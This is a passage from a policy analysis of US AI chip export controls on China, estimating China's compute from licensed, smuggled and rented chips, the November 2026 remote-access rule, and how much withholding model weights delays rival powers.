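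Licensed sales have added little. Grunewald's figure of 40,000 is less than a twentieth of the 879,000 chips the US government had approved by May 2026. Huawei's contribution in 2024 was small too. A 910B is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them equal perhaps 65,000 H100s. Epoch AI cites a later production target of 400,000 for the 910B and its successor, the 910C. Each of those chips needs high-bandwidth memory, which the US has restricted since December 2024.

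Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted chips from 2024 and 2025, then adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases. It also estimated the resale market from journalists' reports about vendors and their sales. The two estimates largely overlap, but neither is based on a count of actual chips. The allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power that China had legally imported or made itself. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, or about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

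SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips would provide more computation for the same power. The total excludes chips Nvidia designed for China, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

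SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its total, and the evidence it has published is weaker. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. But China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a smaller mismatch. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $32,000 per chip, the price implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 100,000 chips.

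Renting chips was generally legal, unlike smuggling them. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that they were not allowed to import.

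The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and others. Grunewald reports that US officials suspect some of the imported chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had located substantially all of them.

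These estimates give a rough total. If 300,000 H100-equivalents is a quarter of China's legal and home-made supply, that supply is about 1.2 million. Adding the middle estimate for smuggling and the lowest one for rentals gives:

1.2 million + 0.66 million + 0.67 million ≈ 2.5 million H100-equivalents

Slightly over half of that is smuggled or rented, though Grunewald puts the share at almost half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI industry needs, though its author admits to much guesswork.

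The sources disagree more about where the chips come from than about the total. ChinaTalk attributes most of its total to Chinese-made chips and rentals, while Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may be a third of the total in China. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips are rented. If the number were near 9 million, rented chips would outnumber all the others several times over.

China has a small share of the world's AI computing power by the lower estimates. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI finds that their share had been falling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as all the chips in China, including smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's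 total from the power capacity of its data centres.

### How many chips a training run needs

Epoch AI also estimates how much computation each model took to train. It labels the figures for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
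| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

Training compute is a poor guide to which company's model is better, at least when the models come out within a few months of each other. xAI's Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only two points higher. GPT-5 took about an eighth as much as Grok 4 and scored higher.

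Chinese training runs grew in 2026. V4 Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and K3's probably took a similar amount. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pretraining took:

6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That would match GPT-4 three and a half years later. Leading American labs rarely disclose training compute, so the size of the gap in 2026 is uncertain.

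None of these runs would use up much of China's supply. At the speed of V3's chips, a lab could pretrain V4 Pro in 100 days on about 3,300 H100s. A run as large as Grok 4's would need:

(5 × 10^26) / (3.4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 170,000 H100s

That is 6% of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. China as a whole has enough chips for such a run, but they are spread across many companies and locations, and a training run needs its chips connected to one another. The same chips are also needed to serve customers and run experiments.

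DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which the export rules at first allowed. By that account, its best-known results depended on a gap in the rules, not on smuggling. It is less clear whether later models depended on smuggling. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

### Why less computation can still mean a short lag

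The computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. By Epoch AI's figures, V3 took 6.2 times less computation than GPT-4 had two years earlier, a saving of about 2.5 times a year. The true rate must have been higher, because V3 also scored 11 points more. Amodei guessed that the cost fell fourfold a year.

Take GPT-5 as the target. It scored 150 in August 2025, on perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese lab that can afford 1 × 10^25 FLOP for a run, about what V4 Pro took, has to wait until the requirement has fallen 6.6-fold. At fourfold a year, that takes:

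ln(6.6) / ln(4) ≈ 1.4 years, or 16 months

At 2.5-fold a year it would take about 25 months.

Moonshot took a little over eight months, releasing Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The fourfold rate explains why a lab with far less computing power isn't many years behind, but not how Moonshot was so quick. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 may be too high, or costs may be falling faster than Amodei guessed. Distillation could account for some of the difference, and so could a follower's knowledge of which methods worked.

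By the same formula, chip controls that leave China with a fixed fraction of American computing power produce a steady lag, which grows only as that fraction shrinks. A lab that always has 6.6 times less computation than was used for the American model it is trying to match stays 16 months behind. Halving that computation would add only six months.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule closes most of the rental route. BIS issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. An exporter now needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule requires a licence for supplying the chips, not for renting out computing time.

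BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is a low threshold for training. With 760 H100s, V3's pretraining would have taken almost five months and V4 Pro's about 14.

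The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a cluster over several buildings. It also covers chips that an owner later switches to Chinese customers, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must also identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

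A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which threaten their supply of new chips but may not deter an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

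The rule leaves other gaps:

- Chinese companies can still rent less than the threshold.
- A supplier that doesn't know who will use its chips does not need a licence under this part of the rule.
- Chinese companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.
- There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people.
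- The rule does nothing about chips that are already in China.

Publishing weights gives the labs another way to reach foreign users. A cloud company in Europe can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and sell access to it without providing computing power to Moonshot. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues.

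Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks reportedly paused related loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The effect on prices looks small so far. Renting Nvidia's B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and has since fallen to $7.19, according to The Business Times.

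### The expected delays

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The estimate comes from the anonymous sources who described the delay to GLM-5.5 in the Reuters story that The Business Times carried. Moonshot may not lose all of that computing power, because the rule allows for licences and leaves several gaps. A company that wants the rule softened also has a reason to describe the damage as severe. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro about three months apart, so the sources must have been counting only some of its models as major.

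Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If the best Chinese model always started 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the average lag would be:

64 + 182/2 = 155 days with a release every six months

64 + 365/2 ≈ 247 days with a release every year

That is an increase from about five months to eight. Other Chinese labs could fill some of the gap with their own releases if they were not equally short of chips. But a lab with fewer chips might also produce weaker models, which this calculation ignores.

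In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis for Tom's Hardware, Ahmed (2026) gives a similar figure, warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That upper limit is only three months more than the lag CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 before the rule existed. Neither figure suggests that losing rented chips would stop Chinese labs from following the frontier.

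### Whether the controls work

Critics of the controls can point to how much restricted computing power Chinese companies have used anyway. They can also argue that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient, as with DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule. But V3's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which would have been useful with any chips, and American labs could apply the same methods to far larger clusters. The controls may have sped up this work in China, but the work seems unlikely to have helped China more than additional chips would have.

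Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis take a position in between. They strongly support some restrictions, but think that badly designed ones damage American interests.

The case for the controls is that their effects take time to appear. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats them as half of a strategy. The other half is investment to increase computing power in the United States and its partners. On this view, a rule is working if the gap in computing power widens, even while Chinese models remain close to American ones. CSIS notes that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and experts think a single frontier model could require millions by 2030. Purchases on that scale would be hard to hide, as Amodei argued.

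China's falling share of world computing power supports this view, as does the long life of the chips. DeepSeek could keep using its H800s after the October 2023 rule, so V3 and R1 were a weak test of that rule.

As expected from this argument, the shortage is clearest in running models for large numbers of people. Final training runs need a few thousand chips for a few months, while demand from users has no such limit. Moonshot, for example, halted new subscriptions after launching K3. The shortage also affects training, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning takes the same kind of computation as answering customers.

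Chinese labs have made their progress under export controls that limited their access to chips but left gaps. A weakness in the written rules helped DeepSeek build its early models more than smuggling did. By 2026, smuggled and rented chips probably made up about half of China's computing power, and Moonshot's reported expectations suggest that it, at least among the leading labs, had come to depend on rented chips. If the November rule holds, the first clear sign should be a late or disappointing major model from Moonshot in 2027.

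## What withholding weights costs a major power

If OpenAI had published the weights of o1-preview in September 2024, Chinese labs could have been running the model within days. Instead they waited 130 days for DeepSeek's R1. The cost of withholding is the difference between the two waits:

delay = time to match the model without its weights − time to put published weights to use

The second wait is short. In a report on protecting weights from theft, RAND (2024) names only two things that someone with a model's weights still needs: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A lab would also want to adapt the model for its own use, as Anysphere did in about two months when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. It would have to do the same with a model of its own, so that time cancels out. Two weeks is a generous allowance for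 setting up servers and software.

| US model | Chinese model that matched it | Time to match | Delay, less two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | R1, in maths and programming | 130 days | 3.8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index | 136 days | 4.0 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro, if Mythos Preview equals Fable 5 | 199 days | 6.1 months |
| GPT-5 | V4 Pro, by CAISI's tests | 260 days | 8.1 months |

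The delay for Mythos Preview is measured from Anthropic's limited release on 7 April 2026. Open-weight models had not matched it at hacking by mid-October, so the delay for hacking was probably longer than the table's figure.

### Errors in both directions

Withholding model weights set China back four to eight months under the conditions of 2024 to 2026. Under other conditions, the delay could be quite different.

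| Condition | As a measure of the cost, the lag is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American labs sold their models' outputs | Too short | Distillation helped Chinese labs catch up |
| Developers published many of their methods | Too short | Chinese labs could skip some research |
| US labs sometimes held back their best models | Too short | The count starts at the public release |
| Published weights could speed up the next model | Too short | The lag covers only one model |
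| Chips were scarce in China | Too long | Part of the lag comes from the chip controls |
| The followers were companies | Too long | A state could pool their chips and staff |

Some of these errors are about as large as the delay itself. Tarun Chhabra says distillation saved Chinese labs six to nine months, and Lambert says it saved them much less. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI says only that distillation made development significantly faster. The lag needs correcting for distillation only if OpenAI and Anthropic might stop selling their models' outputs.

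The delay could also be shorter if Beijing merged the leading labs and doubled the computation behind each model. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, that would save up to six months, most of the delay in the table. Relaxing the chip controls could have the same effect. But this assumes that a lack of computation is what holds the labs back, and merging rival companies with incompatible chips in different cities would itself cause delays.

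### The recipient's next model

The lag measures how long China takes to match a withheld model, but not what a Chinese lab could build with the American weights in the meantime. A hypothetical lab might need six months to match an American model and six more to build its successor. With the weights, it could start on the successor at once. If it could also skip three months of pretraining and data work, it would finish in month 3 instead of month 12. Publishing the weights would therefore bring the successor forward by nine months, although the lag is only six.

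The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, reviewed the risks of open weights in July 2024. It warned in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that rival countries using such weights could put the money they saved on training into products, talent or military uses, and would need fewer chips to get models of similar quality. It added that the size of the effect was unknown.

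The size of the setback from withholding weights is still unknown, and it probably depends on how far behind the major power's labs are. Alibaba and DeepSeek had nearly caught up with Llama 3.1 405B and did not build on it. A lab eight months behind would have more to gain from the weights.

The benefit of obtaining weights once might also be temporary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals finished American weights and algorithmic secrets but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less computing power. A scenario is not evidence, but the reasoning agrees with the formula for chips, in which a lab with a fixed fraction of American computing power has a steady lag. After one publication, the lab would fall back towards that lag as new American models came out, unless American labs published those models too.

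### The case that months are worth little

Withholding weights cannot keep China from getting capabilities that its own models will have by next summer. If the worry is that China will have AI that can design weapons or run a surveillance state, withholding would only delay that by six months.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) argues that denying China computing power is unlikely to preserve the American lead in AI. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that the AI lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three even as Washington tightened chip controls.

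The estimate of two or three months is at the low end, close to what Raschka measures on release days and well below CAISI's estimates of six and eight months. The timing is also weak evidence against the controls, because they had large gaps throughout that period and the lead might have shrunk faster with no controls at all. Still, this record does not support the expectation that withholding will keep China out permanently.

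### The case that months are worth a lot

A six-month gap between closed and open models can matter if somebody uses it. UK AISI calls the gap preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders fix software flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in important software. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, 250 are left after four months and about 60 after eight, so the difference between the shortest and longest delays in the table is large. If they take a year to fix half, about 790 are left after four months and 630 after eight. In that case withholding the weights helps little, and money spent on faster repairs would improve security more than extra months of secrecy.

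The United States also keeps its lead if it withholds each new model, whereas withholding only one delays China once. A six-month lead used to equal about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the pace of June to November 2026, it equals about 17 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and Grok 4 (147).

AI research is the third and most speculative reason. If a lab's best model doubles the speed of its research, six months of exclusive use produces a year's worth of progress at the old speed. A follower without such a model would need a full year to make the same progress, so the lead would double. The effect is weaker if the follower's models are good enough to help too. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes two examples from Moonshot: Kimi K3 wrote a compiler for AI chips that matched or beat the standard tools on the tests it supported, and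 it designed a small chip in a 48-hour run. Clark notes that Moonshot does not mention using either in production.

Clark is mainly concerned about control. Most AI policy assumes that a few companies run the strongest models and can check who uses them, and he argues that publishing weights as strong as K3's breaks that assumption. He is right about K3, but such releases also limit what American companies can achieve by withholding their own weights. If Moonshot publishes a model as good as Fable 5 four or five months later, criminal groups will get the capability then too, whatever Anthropic does with its weights.

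### Too few chips to use the weights widely

A country can have excellent weights and still lack the computing power to give most of its companies access to the model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of global computing power at 77% and China's at 12%. It describes the overall American advantage as roughly tenfold, and compares chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but not in large numbers or at low cost.

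RAND also compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number would depend on how many chips a country has. If a model fills eight H200s and China set aside 280,000 of these chips for it, a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's total supply, China could run 35,000 copies, each able to serve many users at once. Ten times the chips would run 350,000 copies. Better weights would improve each copy's work but not increase the number of copies, so China would gain much less from them than the United States does.

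On this view, Washington should worry less about who has the best model and more about who can use AI across an economy. RAND expected China to match American models in 2025 and thought this would not be decisive. By the broader measurements, China still had not matched them at the end of 2026, which if anything strengthens RAND's case for the chip controls.

But some uses need few chips. An intelligence agency with a few hundred servers could run thousands of attacks like those in UK AISI's tests, and a lab could use a similar number to generate training data for its next model. A chip shortage therefore limits how much published weights would help China's economy far more than how much they would help its hackers or AI researchers.

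### NTIA and Zuckerberg

NTIA concluded in 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights yet. It found too little evidence that open weights added to existing risks, but also too little to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what would count as too much risk, and keep the power to act. It also pointed out that if other countries capable of building such models published theirs, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy".

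That last point has become stronger since Chinese labs took the lead in open weights. In 2024 NTIA could still write that many open American models were better than most closed models from other countries. The point applies less well to the best closed American models, because nobody else publishes anything as good for several months. NTIA's plan also depended on the government watching the gap between open and closed models, which is harder for outsiders to check now that CAISI has stopped publishing.

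In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies are good at their work and a model fits on a thumb drive. He argued that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities went without. He also wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By July 2025, he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

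In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to open weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In Meta's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he supports the chip controls and says they have slowed foreign labs, but he opposes restrictions on foreign open models and wants to protect distillation. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

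If two months are so valuable, publishing the best American weights gives away a lot, because according to the table it gives away four months or more. Zuckerberg's best defence is that Meta does not make the strongest American models. Publishing Muse Spark 1.2 does the United States little harm if Moonshot already has a model as good, and it gives American companies an alternative to Kimi and Qwen. This is a good argument for publishing models behind the frontier, but not for publishing Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

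Zuckerberg also argues on security grounds that one person with sole access to a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, defenders would use it to harden every system. He adds that police and armies would have more computing power than criminals. But an attacker needs to find only one flaw, and hospitals and water companies are slow to install fixes. Defenders can also use a closed model through its developer's service without giving adversaries the weights. Zuckerberg's own proposal largely fits this approach, since he wants labs to give the government early versions of new models during training so that engineers can repair critical systems before release.

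### Theft

Withholding weights achieves nothing against a country that has already stolen them, and Zuckerberg fairly objects that models that fit on a thumb drive are relatively easy to steal. RAND's 2024 report counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The two were Meta's first Llama and a model from the French company Mistral.

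RAND sorts defences into five security levels, from stopping amateurs (level 1) to withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states (level 5). In an undated talk, *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 or moving to level 3, with a few starting on level 4. Her group published the first version of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), only in May 2026. It seems unlikely that any lab could reliably keep out Chinese intelligence today.

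Stealing weights is still harder than downloading them. They take up terabytes, and RAND expects them to grow, which makes an unusual transfer easier to notice. Through a hidden connection of 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte takes:

(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^7 bits per second) = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

An insider with a drive could copy the weights much faster, but most staff only need to use the model, and a lab can set up its systems so that they can't copy it.

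A chance of theft reduces the value of withholding without removing it. If China needs six months to match a model, and has an even chance of stealing the weights after two, the expected wait is:

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 months

If American labs published their weights, Chinese labs would not have to wait at all. The Chinese labs' behavior also suggests that they do not have the best American weights. If Moonshot had a copy of Claude, it would have had little reason to collect 23 million of Claude's answers through accounts that Anthropic could close. An intelligence agency might hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies, and published models would not reveal this. The sensible response to that possibility is better security, since publishing the weights for fear of theft would guarantee that China had them.

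### Other countries

All the evidence so far comes from one country, but step 1 of the argument is about major powers in general. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States.

After China, France has come closest to matching the best American models. Epoch AI scores Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, at 134.9, which is 12 points below the best American model of the time, OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek's updated R1 came out three weeks later and was 5 points below o3. Mistral's model did not reason at length before answering, so DeepSeek's March version of V3 is a fairer comparison. V3 scored 136.5, and the margins of error overlap. Mistral could build a base model nearly as good as DeepSeek's but was slower to add reasoning training. It could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, so chip controls can't explain the difference.

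The United Arab Emirates shows that chips and money are not enough. In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Falcon took more computation to train than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later, but it was only slightly better than Llama 2. Its developer lacked the mixture-of-experts design and other methods that made V3 efficient, some of which nobody had published yet.

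Since then, developers in several of these countries have started from other developers' weights. Abu Dhabi's K2 Think, released in September 2025, is a Qwen model with further training. The Indian start-up Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a Mistral model that year, and the Russian bank T-Bank built T-Pro on Qwen. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop its own national models. These examples are at least a year old, so they are better evidence of where the countries started than of their progress since.

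China combined several advantages that these countries had only in part. Even under the controls, it had perhaps 2.5 million H100-equivalents and several well-funded labs that competed with and learned from one another. It also had large technology companies with their own data and cloud services, and hundreds of engineers who could design a training run for awkward hardware. France had the engineers but fewer labs, and the Emirates had the money. The claim that a major power can train its own models is therefore well supported for China but not for Russia or India.

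Withholding American weights does not delay those countries much more than it delays China, however, because they can download Chinese weights. A lab in Moscow with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot kept its next flagship closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, and other Chinese labs followed, the lab in Moscow might have to use something like Amazon's Ergo, which is almost three months further behind. For a country without a strong lab of its own, the delay depends as much on what Chinese companies publish as on what American companies withhold.
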